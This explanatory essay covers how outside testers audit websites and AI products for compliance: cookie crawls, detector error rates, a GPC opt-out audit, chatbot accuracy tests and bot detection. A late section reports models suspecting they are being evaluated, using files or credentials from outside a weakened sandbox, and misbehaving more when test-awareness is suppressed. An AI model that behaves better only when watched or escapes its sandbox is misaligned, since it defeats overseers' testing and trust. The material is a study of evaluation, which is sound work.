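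Another organisation, Forum AI, ran the most similar later test, putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That is higher than the 17% of answers in which the EBU's journalists found significant factual errors, but lower than the 48% in which they found errors of any size. The two tests used different questions, products and graders, so neither comparison is good evidence of a trend.

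### Why a chatbot needs repeated trials

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in most products the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a correct answer now and a wrong one a minute later, even if nobody has changed the product.

Websites also vary between visits, as the repeated crawls of the same sites showed. But in Europe, one log of a tracking cookie stored too early is enough for a suspected violation, even if the next hundred visits are clean. One bad answer from a chatbot likewise proves that the product can give such an answer. Hardly anyone disputes this, including the companies, so the argument is usually about how often it happens, which a single answer can't show.

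A test that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. Suppose a tester asks 300 questions and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. By the usual 95% standard, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 1% but nothing lower. Dividing three by the number of questions gives roughly this upper limit. If a product received a million such questions a day, a 1% failure rate would cause 10,000 failures daily, and a 300-question test could still find none.

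The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure.

| True failure rate | 1 trial | 30 trials | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

All of this assumes the trials are independent. Three hundred questions in one long conversation are not independent, because each answer can affect the next. Asking one question 300 times measures how reliably the product answers that question, but asking 300 different questions can show more about how it handles the range of things people ask.

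The EBU study collected many answers to only 30 questions. It found significant issues in 45% of the answers, and the simple margin-of-error formula gives that figure a margin of only about two points either way. Yet even with sourcing left out, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 9%, for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, to 48%, for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could have moved the total by more than two points. Each broadcaster also collected just one answer per question from each assistant, so if ChatGPT got a question about tariffs wrong in Norwegian, the data can't show whether it nearly always does or did so once by chance.

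Asking every question ten times would have fixed this, but journalists would have had to read some 27,000 answers. Repeating a crawl doesn't require that labour. AI graders would reduce the work, but a tester would then have to measure the graders' mistakes as well. The product also keeps changing. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that auditors should treat auditing as continuous statistical monitoring and keep re-estimating the risk that a system breaks a stated limit. This would be expensive for an outsider who pays for every query.

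### Recording what an assistant sends

Outsiders can also study what data an AI product sends, and to whom. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) examines ten popular AI browser assistants, which are browser extensions that summarise pages or answer questions about them. (Vekaria is also the first author of *SoK*, the survey of web tracking research.) These extensions can read whatever the browser displays, but they run on the researcher's machine, so the researcher can record the data they send and where it goes.

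Nine of the ten assistants relied on a remote server to write their responses. Some sent the server the full code of the page on the screen, and some did so without the user asking for anything, for instance after a web search. One assistant, Merlin, also collected what the user had typed into forms. When the researchers used it on a university health portal and on a page of the US tax agency, it sent medical records and a social security number. Merlin and another assistant, Sider, passed identifiers for the user and the conversation to Google Analytics, the same service that crawlers keep finding on ordinary websites. Merlin also passed on the text of the user's question.

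A record of the messages a browser sends is the closest AI equivalent of the cookie log. If a recorded message contains the social security number, it shows that the number left the browser, without the need for a confidence interval or a panel of journalists.

The recording can't show what the company does with the data afterwards, so Vekaria and colleagues had to question the assistants. They let each one pick up clues about an invented user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, then tested whether its answers reflected them. Four assistants showed signs of profiling on all five attributes, while Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs. These results come from generated answers, so they are subject to chance variation, like those of any other chatbot test.

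More recent work examines agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by using tools such as web search. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) compares what an agent does with what its privacy policy promises. Several language models first read the policy and vote on what it says, turning each promise into an entry that lists the type of data, how the company collects it, what it is for, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. While the agent works, a program on the user's computer checks the agent's inputs and outputs for personal data. If the user asks the agent to look up a friend by email address, AudAgent detects the address as it goes to the search tool, classifies it as "contact information", and checks whether the policy allows that recipient.

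Zheng and colleagues ran tests with social security numbers and found that many policies had no explicit safeguard for them. Many agents, including some running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to pass the numbers to outside tools. AudAgent can block the transfer even when the policy permits it.

The method works only if the agent's control program, which decides which tool to call, runs on the user's own device, as it does for agents built with open frameworks such as Microsoft's AutoGen. If the control program runs on the vendor's servers, the user sees the request and the result, but not which tools received the data in between. The user also can't check a promise to delete chats after 30 days, because the chats are stored on computers the user can't inspect.

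## Deciding that an observation breaks a rule

A cookie log can show that a company stored a code before the visitor clicked anything. To call the storage illegal, a tester must restate the legal duty as a test that the log can fail, and then decide how far to trust the program that runs the test.

### Turning consent into 22 requirements

The GDPR defines valid consent in a single sentence, but applying that definition to a concrete banner is "far from straightforward" (Bielova, Santos and Gray, 2023, *Two Worlds Apart!*). Santos, Bielova and Matte (2020) had tried to do this systematically in *Are cookie banners indeed compliant with the law?* Their team of lawyers and computer scientists split the law into 22 requirements and defined what would violate each one. "Freely given", for instance, became two requirements: a site must not merge the request for consent into a contract, and it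 must not shut out visitors who refuse. For each requirement, the team asked whether detecting a violation would take an expert with software, a person looking at the site, or a study of users.

| Requirement | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| No identifier stored before consent | Software or a person, but only partly |
| No wall that blocks visitors who don't accept | A person |
| A balanced choice between accepting and refusing | A person |
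| The stored choice matches the click | Software and a person together, but only partly |
| Clear and plain language | A study of users |
| Third parties learn when a visitor withdraws consent | Nobody |

Software alone could not fully check any of the 22 requirements. A person could fully check about a dozen, and three depended on what ordinary visitors understand or can find. Nobody could check the last requirement in the table, because websites have no standard way of passing on a withdrawal of consent, so a tester doesn't know what message to look for.

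The violation in the first row, storing a cookie too early, is sometimes easy to record but can be harder than it looks. In July 2019, eBay's front page stored an advertising cookie called IDE before the visitor could choose, and Santos and colleagues use this as their example of a violation. To establish a violation, the tester has to know that the stored text identifies the browser, search every place where a browser can store things, and know what the identifier is for, because the legal exemptions depend on purpose. Companies' own explanations may not make that purpose clear. The advertising company PubMatic described one of its cookies as "used to determine if repixeling is in progress".

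The requirements also differ in legal weight. Only 12 of the 22 rest on legislation or court rulings. The others come from regulators' guidance or from the team's own reading of the law and the technology. Regulators don't always agree. In 2020 the Irish authority wanted sites to ask for consent again after six months at most, while the Spanish one allowed 24 months. A banner that stored an "accept" for a year would therefore have failed a test based on the Irish guidance but passed one based on the Spanish.

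### Why careful researchers write "suspected violation"

In their own crawl, Matte and colleagues tested for only four violations. One was storing positive consent before the visitor had made a choice, which 141 of 1,426 sites did. A legal scholar on the team had traced each violation to the legislation, court rulings and official guidance. They still called them "suspected violations", because only a court that had looked into the facts of each case could decide whether the law had been broken. They also held that the website and its CMP share responsibility, and a crawler can't tell which one made the mistake.

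*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* is cautious for different reasons. It leaves out walls that block visitors who refuse consent, since countries interpret the law on them differently. It calls early cookies "potential" violations of the ePrivacy Directive because its archived pages were captured from American addresses, and a site might treat a European visitor differently.

In *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, Santos and Rossi (2021) make a bolder claim. They read about 400 banners by hand and concluded that 89% violated the law. They found vague purposes, such as "user experience enhancement", in 61% of the banners and positive framing in 30%. Reading by hand was probably the right method, since vagueness is hard for software to judge. But a court could draw the line between vague and specific purposes somewhere else, so it would have been safer to call these violations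 "suspected" too.

### What a detector's error rates allow

Testing thousands of banners requires software, which can flag banners that follow the rule and miss some that break it. The tool in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* looks for banners with no reject button. Of the banners it flags, 91.5% really have no reject button (its precision), and it finds 65.2% of all the banners without one (its recall).

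Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 banners lack a reject button. The tool finds 65.2% of them, or 2,608, and misses the other 1,392. If those 2,608 are 91.5% of the banners it flags, it flags about 2,850 in total, and about 240 of those do have a reject button.

These numbers are good enough to estimate how common the problem is. The tool wrongly flags 242 of the 6,000 acceptable banners, a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The true share of banners without a button is then

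(share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate),

which here is (28.5% − 4.0%) ÷ (65.2% − 4.0%), or 40%. The estimate doesn't require knowing which banners the tool got wrong.

Somebody has to open and check every flagged site before accusing its owner. A campaigner who wrote to the owners of all 2,850 flagged sites without checking would wrongly accuse about 240 of them, and the tool's output would not show which. Checking at a minute per site takes about 48 hours, which is feasible. That leaves about 2,600 sound cases, although the owners of the 1,392 sites the tool missed will not be contacted.

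Precision also falls as websites improve. If the tool's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same but only 1,000 of the 10,000 banners lack the button, the results change like this:

| | 4,000 lack the button | 1,000 lack the button |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 2,608 | 652 |
| Wrongly flagged | 242 | 363 |
| Missed | 1,392 | 348 |
| Precision | 91.5% | 64% |

More than a third of the flagged sites would now be compliant, even though the software is the same. The total flagged, 1,015, would also slightly exceed the true number of sites breaking the rule. The study treats its results as a lower bound. This is reasonable because most of the sites it examined still failed, but that assumption could be wrong for a country where nearly every banner has the button.

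A tester can often reduce false positives by accepting more missed cases, or the reverse. *Cookiescanner* (Gundelach and Herrmann, 2023) reports that hand-compiled lists were the most precise way to find cookie banners, but that keyword searches found more of them. The lists are the better choice for complaints against named companies.

### The webXray audit

California law restricts selling and sharing data, and setting an advertising cookie is neither, so even a perfect cookie detector could not show on its own that a site broke the law. This problem affected an audit by webXray, a company that checks websites for privacy violations. The audit tested whether sites popular with Californians obeyed Global Privacy Control (GPC), the browser's opt-out signal. PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* reports that in March 2026 webXray visited 7,634 sites twice each,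 once with GPC on and once with it off, using ordinary Chrome and a Californian home internet address. With GPC on, 4,170 of the sites, or 55%, still set advertising cookies.

| Company | Advertising cookies set with GPC on | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 11,021 | 86% |
| Meta | 1,293 | 69% |
| Microsoft | 7,550 | 50% |

MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026) gives slightly different figures, 7,587 sites and 87% for Google.

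To calculate failure rates, webXray divided the number of cookies set with Global Privacy Control (GPC) on by the number set with it off, so a site with four Google cookies counts four times. Google's failure rate of 86% implies about 12,800 cookies with GPC off, of which turning it on removed roughly one in seven. The rate is easy to misread as a share of requests, and The Record's *Big tech fails to opt-out users requesting not to be tracked* reports that Google allegedly ignored opt-out requests 86% of the time.

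The audit's best evidence is a record of individual messages. The browser sent Google's server a signal that the visitor had opted out, and the server responded by instructing the browser to store IDE, the same cookie that eBay's page had set in 2019. A Microsoft server did the same with a cookie called MUID, which lasts a year. Meta's tracking code, which website owners paste into their own pages, doesn't check for the signal. webXray also evaluated 11 CMPs, and none reliably blocked advertising cookies after an opt-out. Three that Google had certified failed between 77% and 91% of the time.

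All three companies disputed the findings, and KQED's *What Is the Point of California's Privacy Laws* has their fullest replies. Google called the report "a fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work" and said it honours opt-outs provided by advertisers and publishers. On this view, the website has to tell Google that a user has opted out. Hausladen, Akubilo and colleagues (2025), who study GPC, agree that a site receiving the signal must pass it on to its third parties. CalPrivacy's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026), a set of slides shown to the state privacy agency's board, likewise compares GPC to a little robot that pushes a website's opt-out button. But Google's server had received the signal directly. Whether that alone obliged Google to act is a legal question that can't be settled from the log.

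In *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*, Pixel Envy guesses that the failure rates are below 100% because some developers customised the code to comply. If so, website owners have some control over the result, as Google implies, though many evidently don't use it.

Meta replied that GPC restricts how data is shared, not how it is collected, and that Meta requires advertisers to send only data they have the right to share. But when a shop's page sends Meta data about a visit, the shop is sharing the data that Meta collects, so Meta's reply may justify its own part in the transfer but not the shop's.

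Microsoft said that it opts users out of having their data shared for personalised advertising, but that "certain Microsoft cookies are necessary for operational purposes" and may remain. webXray replies that this can't excuse the MUID cookie, which it classes as an advertising tracker. webXray may be right, but a company could use an identifier to detect fraudulent clicks and keep it out of advertising profiles. The browser's log would look the same whether or not the company also used the identifier for advertising.

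A cookie doesn't prove sale or sharing. The law is about information that a business makes available to a third party, whereas the cookie travels from the third party to the browser. The browser's request had already sent the information about the visit, and would have done so even if the server had set no cookie. The transfer may also be lawful if the recipient works for the site under a restrictive contract. The webXray log does show that the site's page made the browser contact an advertising company, that the company's server received an objection, and that the server then stored a long-lasting code anyway. That is a good reason for a regulator to demand the contract and ask what the code is for.

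webXray also estimated that the sites could owe $5.8 billion. It multiplied the 4,170 sites by about $1.39 million, the average of six earlier Californian penalties. This assumes that the law covers every site's owner, that every site broke it, and that the six cases regulators chose to pursue were typical. Some of the uncertainty was lost in the coverage as well. The report had written of "raising the spectre" of non-compliance on an industrial scale, while the headline of The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* stated it as a finding, although the article beneath it was more careful.

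Tom Kemp, the privacy agency's executive director, told The Markup that the agency had no comment on the specific findings but appreciated that the report "brings visibility to the importance of opt out rights". California's Department of Justice also declined to discuss the findings and explained how to report a violation. In August the privacy agency voted to advance formal rulemaking on opt-out signals, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

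webXray profits from findings like these. According to KQED, it advises companies on compliance and looks for violations on behalf of law firms pursuing class actions. Its founder, Timothy Libert, led cookie policy at Google from 2021 to 2023, so he knows the subject well, but he is also a public critic of his former employer. Meta called the audit "a blatant marketing ploy". The commercial interest is a reason to distrust the $5.8 billion and the decision to count every advertising cookie as a failure. It matters less for the recorded messages, because anyone with a Californian internet connection can repeat the two visits.

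### AI rules that one output can break

As with the European cookie rule, a single event can appear to break some rules for AI products. The clearest examples are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that offer image, audio, video or text generators must mark the output so that software can detect it, although lawmakers gave products already on the market longer to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

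To test the marking rule, a tester can request a picture, save the original file and look for the mark. Some watermarks are invisible without the company's own detector, so failing to find a mark doesn't prove that none exists, much as with hidden identifiers in a browser. If a deepfake lacks a caption, the company that built the generator may not have broken the rule, because the duty to disclose falls on whoever used the generator.

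Some images are illegal in themselves. British law, for example, has covered computer-made "pseudo-photographs" of child sexual abuse since the 1990s, and one image is enough. But criminal offences usually depend on what somebody knew or intended, so the image alone doesn't show whether the user, the company or both committed one. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 is easier to apply to a platform. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. That person can check whether the platform met the deadline using only a copy of the request and the time it was sent.

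### Duties to assess and reduce risk

Other laws regulate how a company manages risk without limiting how many bad outputs its system may produce, so a tester has no threshold to compare a count with. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since August 2026.

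Suppose a tester asks an image generator 1,000 times to undress someone in a photograph, and it complies 50 times. Neither law sets a maximum failure rate. The company may have tested the feature carefully and chosen sensible filters that sometimes fail, or it may have done nothing. Even if the generator had refused all 1,000 requests, the company could still have broken the law by never assessing the risk. The counts of Grok's images are strong evidence about whether X's safeguards were effective, but establishing whether X assessed the risk before launch requires checking for a written risk assessment and its date.

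| Duty in force in 2026 | Can one event break it? | What else the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (AI Act, Article 50) | Yes | Whether it was already obvious |
| Mark generated content (AI Act, Article 50) | Yes | A suitable detector and the product's launch date |
| Don't make or distribute child sexual abuse images | Yes | Who was responsible and what they knew |
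| Remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours (Take It Down Act) | Yes | Proof of a valid request |
| Assess and reduce a large platform's risks (Digital Services Act) | Usually not | The assessment and the measures taken |
| Evaluate powerful models and reduce their risks (AI Act, Article 55) | Usually not | The developer's tests and incident records |

One law can contain both kinds of duty. California's statute on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires an operator to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. A tester can check that in a single conversation. The statute also requires the operator to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish details of the protocol. A tester can check whether the details are online and can record a conversation that seems to contradict them, but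 can't see whether the operator follows the protocol in general.

Outside tests probably help most with risk duties when they reveal such contradictions, much as Tang and colleagues could hold websites to their own cookie declarations. California's law on frontier AI, also in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework that a safeguard will block a certain kind of request, and a tester gets past it in half of 200 attempts, the regulator can ask the developer about that specific promise.

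## Whether the test sees what users see

A crawler can log every cookie correctly during a visit that few people would ever make. It usually runs an empty browser on a rented computer in a data centre and loads only the front page. Most people use a home connection and a browser with months of stored cookies, and they log in to some sites. Chatbot testers have the same problem when they send questions through an API that ordinary customers never use.

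How closely a test must match what users see depends on the claim. An empty browser in Paris is the right tool for showing that a site stores an advertising cookie before a new visitor has agreed to anything. A claim about how much tracking people encounter, or how often a chatbot misinforms its users, needs a test that resembles ordinary use.

### What a crawler misses when it ignores the banner

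After the GDPR took effect in 2018, HTTP Archive, a project that regularly records popular websites, found trackers on fewer and fewer European sites. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2022), in *The Internet with Privacy Policies*, argue that this decline was an artefact. HTTP Archive's crawler doesn't click on consent banners, so it records only what a site does before the visitor accepts, and many sites had begun to load trackers only after the visitor accepted.

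To measure the difference, they built Priv-Accept, a crawler that accepts consent banners. It searches each page for 258 phrases the team collected by hand, from "Ok", the most common, to a German button that translates as "Select all, keep reading and support our work". In April 2021 it visited 12,277 sites popular in the United States or in five European countries, and found and accepted a banner on about 63% of them. The team counted a company as a tracker if it appeared on at least two of three public lists and set a cookie lasting more than a month.

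| Average trackers per site | 2016 crawl | 2021, before accepting | 2021, after accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 35 | 5.7 | 30.9 |
| Sport | 27 | 4.6 | 21.0 |

Anyone who compared Englehardt and Narayanan's 2016 figures with the "before" column would conclude that news sites had dropped more than 80% of their trackers in five years. Counting trackers after the click, the drop is about 12%, and even that may be due to differences in how the two teams chose sites and identified trackers.

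Opening five more pages on each news site raised the average again, to 47.7. Repeating the visits had a much smaller effect. Across all sites, making five rounds of visits instead of one raised the average number of trackers after accepting from 6.5 to 7.8.

Jha and colleagues also ran the crawler from Amazon's data centres in Ohio, California, Japan and Brazil. From these locations, it accepted banners on roughly 1,150 to 1,200 fewer sites, and screenshots of a sample of those sites confirmed that they displayed no banner. More sites also tracked the crawler immediately. A tester in Ohio could therefore accuse a site of tracking Europeans without consent when it does so only to Americans. Studies of archived pages captured in the United States also have to check for this error.

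Priv-Accept shows the web as a visitor who always accepts would see it, while the crawls that click "reject" come closer to what a visitor who always refuses would see. Some real visitors accept and others refuse, so their average exposure depends on the share who accept. If 70% of a news site's visitors accepted and the rest encountered only the trackers that load before any choice, the average would be about 23 trackers, which neither kind of crawl would measure.

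### Crawlers compared with people

Zeber, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing*, compared a crawl with what real people's browsers recorded. Most of the team worked at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. They put OpenWPM's recording code into a Firefox extension, which recorded 30 million site visits by about 52,000 volunteers in July and August 2019. In the same period, an OpenWPM crawler in Google's cloud visited 102,330 pages, including inner pages of popular sites.

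The crawler encountered more trackers than the volunteers did. On the median popular site, it contacted 6.1 tracking domains per visit, compared with 1.9 for the volunteers. In 99% of visits to these sites, the volunteers' browsers contacted no more than eight trackers, while the crawler contacted as many as 26.

Zeber and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. One is cookie syncing, in which advertising companies match their separate ID numbers for the same browser. They need to do this only once for a returning visitor, but a crawler that starts each visit with an empty browser looks new every time, so they do it again. Mozilla was also turning on tracking-cookie blocking for its users during the study, so some volunteers had a protection that the crawler lacked.

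They doubt that special treatment of crawlers explains much, partly because crawls from a home address and a cloud address gave fairly similar results. But that comparison tests only the effect of the address. Both crawls used an automated browser, so a site that recognised automation could have treated them alike.

Many companies may still have tracked the volunteers, despite their lower figure. When the same person returned to a site a day later, the two sets of third parties overlapped by only 40% on average, so over a few weeks a person might encounter more companies than the crawler found in one visit.

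Crawlers can also miss tracking that users encounter. In *Beyond the Crawl*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic (2025) paid 30 people to visit a combined 3,000 popular sites in the summer of 2024, while a Chrome extension recorded the scripts. A crawl of the same sites missed 45% of the sites where participants had encountered fingerprinting. Some of the scripts ran only on login pages or after the visitor accepted a consent banner. Others ran only after detecting signs of a human, such as mouse movement.

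Instead of letting participants browse naturally, the researchers gave each of them a list of 100 sites and asked them to open at least ten pages on each, including login pages, and to solve any CAPTCHAs. This may explain why Zeber and colleagues, who watched people browse as they pleased, found fingerprinting on about 12% of popular sites in both their datasets, although the scripts often came from different companies.

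No single correction can turn crawl results into an estimate of what people experience. A crawler may contact three times as many trackers as a person visiting the same site, but miss nearly half of the sites that fingerprint people who log in and click around.

### Two routes to the same chatbot

AI companies sell access to their models through a developer interface, or API, which lets a program send text and receive an answer. It suits testers because they can automate thousands of questions and often choose a particular version of the model. The consumer app may add standing instructions, filters, web search and memory of earlier conversations, so its users may get different answers from the ones a tester records.

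Tests of AI models on election questions have repeatedly had this problem. In January 2024 about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five leading models on questions voters might ask, and rated half of the answers inaccurate. They acknowledged in their Las Vegas Sun article that they had used developer interfaces, which "don't always provide the same answers as the chatbot web interfaces".

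The same issue came up before the American midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots done for Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had found similar results on the web version.

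Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a safeguard that exists only in the app doesn't affect the answers a tester gets by bypassing it. The reply answers much of the objection, but how much depends on the size of the second test. Suppose a tester put a different set of 100 questions to Claude through each route, and a third of the answers were wrong on each. The margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the app's safeguards could be preventing a real share of the errors without the tester noticing. Using the same questions for both routes usually narrows the margin, because the tester can compare the answers pair by pair.

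Anthropic could also settle the question by naming the safeguards and showing how many of the wrong answers they would have corrected. Even if the app does better, the developer-interface results still matter because other companies build products on that interface, and a voter who uses one of those products gets whatever safeguards that company has added.

Two people using the same app may get different answers. Hsu's New York Times article *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project on this by the researchers Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III. They said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, and that they were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously.

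Testing what users see is difficult partly because a chatbot can give the same user different answers to the same question. If a retired farmer and a student get different answers about a candidate, the cause could be the app's memory of their earlier conversations, their locations, the wording of their questions, or chance. To isolate the effect of memory, a tester would need to ask the same question perhaps 50 times from an account with a long history and 50 times from an empty one, in the same place and the same week. If the answers differ as much within each account as between the two, memory probably isn't the explanation.

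Location can matter more for a chatbot than for a website. An app may use a visitor's approximate location to answer a voter who asks "When do I have to register?", while a program using the developer interface may supply no location. Companies also release features in some countries before others. A tester in London who uses a British account to check answers for Ohio voters is therefore testing under conditions that few of those voters share.

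The product may also change during a test. In May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the account's standing instructions. Someone who had tested Grok the week before would have had accurate but outdated results, and someone testing through the developer interface might not have seen the change at all.

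Websites change quickly too. Zeber and colleagues found that when they repeated a crawl within a week, typically fewer than half of the addresses that served fingerprinting scripts were the same. A crawler can save each script and compare it with next week's version, but a chatbot tester can't copy the chatbot's standing instructions or filters. The tester has to infer changes from the answers, for instance by asking the same questions every day and looking for a sudden shift.

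### How websites recognise a crawler

A website can also deliberately treat a tester differently if it can tell that the visitor is automated. Automated visitors are often easy to detect. Browsers controlled by Selenium, which OpenWPM relies on, set a property called navigator.webdriver to "true", and any script on the page can read it. *Analysing and strengthening OpenWPM's reliability* (Krumnow, Jonker and Karsch, 2022) lists many other signs. For example, OpenWPM opened its browser windows at standard sizes and positions, and a browser running without a screen lacked thousands of graphics properties. Krumnow and his colleagues built a detector from such signs, and in their tests it identified OpenWPM every time.

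They then scanned 100,000 popular sites and found scripts that checked for automation on about 14% of front pages, and on 19% of sites when they also opened up to three inner pages. On 356 sites, scripts looked for traces of OpenWPM specifically. Most of those scripts came from CHEQ, a company that fights advertising fraud. Websites ordinarily look for bots to stop fake clicks on advertisements, copying of content and attempts to log in with stolen passwords, so the defences that catch researchers were probably not aimed at them.

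A site that checks for automation doesn't necessarily act on the result. To see whether sites respond differently, Krumnow and colleagues wrote an extension that hides the signs of automation, and ran OpenWPM with and without it side by side on 1,417 sites with detectors. The disguised crawler received 46% more audio and video files and 57% fewer cookies that looked capable of tracking (2,282 compared with 5,307). Advertising and tracking requests made up almost the same share of traffic for both crawlers.

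That last result is the opposite of what one might expect from websites with something to hide, and the experiment doesn't show why it happened. Given this result, a tester can't assume that detection makes a website's results look better, and a study counting cookies may be further off than one counting requests. The sites all had known detectors, so the effect would probably be smaller in a broader sample.

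Many sites now block suspected bots outright. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent four browser set-ups to 10,000 popular sites from a German data centre between late February and early March 2026. They recorded how often sites refused each one, for example with an "access forbidden" page.

| | With a visible window | Headless (no window) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 7.2% | 15.2% |
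| Firefox | 6.8% | 6.8% |

The difference for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, arose because in headless mode it sends every site the name "HeadlessChrome". When the researchers changed the name to "Chrome" and revisited the sites that had refused only this set-up, 590 of the 784 that responded let the browser in. Researchers who use Firefox, as OpenWPM does, avoid this problem, but scripts on 46% of the sites Gundelach and colleagues could examine checked for at least one sign that only automated browsers have.

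Refusals depend largely on which company delivers a site's pages. Of the sites behind Cloudflare, 37% refused at least one of the four set-ups, compared with 5% of sites on Google's infrastructure. Akamai, another delivery company, mostly returned generic error pages, which a researcher could easily mistake for a broken site. A crawl may therefore miss a particular part of the web without the researcher noticing.

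Suppose 15% of sites refuse a crawler, and it finds suspected violations on 60% of the rest. The true share for the whole list could be anywhere from 51%, if none of the missing sites has a violation, to 66%, if all of them do. At a refusal rate of 7%, the range is 56% to 63%. This uncertainty is tolerable if researchers report it, but few do. Gundelach and colleagues read 81 crawling studies published between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% did not discuss blocking and only 5% gave a blocking rate.

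The demand for AI training data has made this worse, because companies that sell bot detection now advertise it as a defence against AI firms that copy websites. Privacy researchers' crawlers use much the same tools as those AI firms' crawlers.

### When a model suspects a test

An AI company could treat testers differently in the same way. It can see which account and IP address each question comes from and how often that account sends them, so 3,000 similar questions from a university would stand out. It could then give that account a more careful version of the product. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a precedent from the car industry, where Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the car's pollution while the test lasted.

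In evaluation awareness, by contrast, the AI model itself recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Nobody at the company has to intend this or tell the model. The model may infer it from details of the task, such as an email containing a password that nobody would put in an email, or a fictional company with only the three employees the story requires. Unlike Volkswagen's deception, which left code that investigators could find, a model's suspicion may leave only a remark in its written reasoning, or no trace at all.

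The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the Institute reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic found in its own tests that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

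The 96% doesn't show that the model behaved differently, and considering that something might be a test is weaker than concluding that it is one. The figure also needs a comparison with real work. If Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility just as often during real customers' tasks, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use, and it could hardly behave well only in tests.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 4% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 10% of real tasks, testers will measure a violation rate of about 1.1%, while the rate in real use will be 3.7%, more than three times as high. But if the model breaks the rule in 1% of tasks whatever it suspects, the test result will be accurate even if the model suspects a test in every test case. The rate of suspicion during testing can be the same in both situations,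 so testers can't use it to tell which one applies.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment that should confine the model. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The drop could mean only that the new model is better at spotting the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar rate, 3.3%. If it was among the models that voiced suspicion less often, that would be weak evidence that suspicion doesn't fully explain the low rates, because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

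More direct evidence requires keeping the task the same while changing how likely the model is to recognise it as a test. A tester can run the task in crude and realistic versions and compare the behaviour. Someone with access to the model's internals can go further and suppress the activity associated with the idea of being tested. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and reported that misbehaviour became moderately more common in some cases. Awareness can therefore affect behaviour, at least in some models, but an outside auditor can't repeat that experiment on a commercial product. The auditor may not even see the model's reasoning, since many products show users only a summary.

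For many outside audits, the problem is smaller than the 96% figure suggests. "When is the deadline to register to vote in Ohio?" looks the same whether a voter or a tester asks it. The staged scenarios in alignment evaluations, which have a plot and a planted temptation, contain far more signs of a test. A test of how a chatbot handles a teenager in distress falls somewhere in between, because the auditor has to invent the teenager, and the model may detect that.

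### Realistic accounts, donated data and public outputs

The most obvious remedy is for testers to look like customers. On the web, they can use a full browser with a visible window and a home internet connection in the right country, and click on the cookie banner. For a chatbot, they can use the ordinary app on a free or standard subscription, with a location and history that match the person they are imitating. These accounts take a long time to build, and some companies' terms forbid them.

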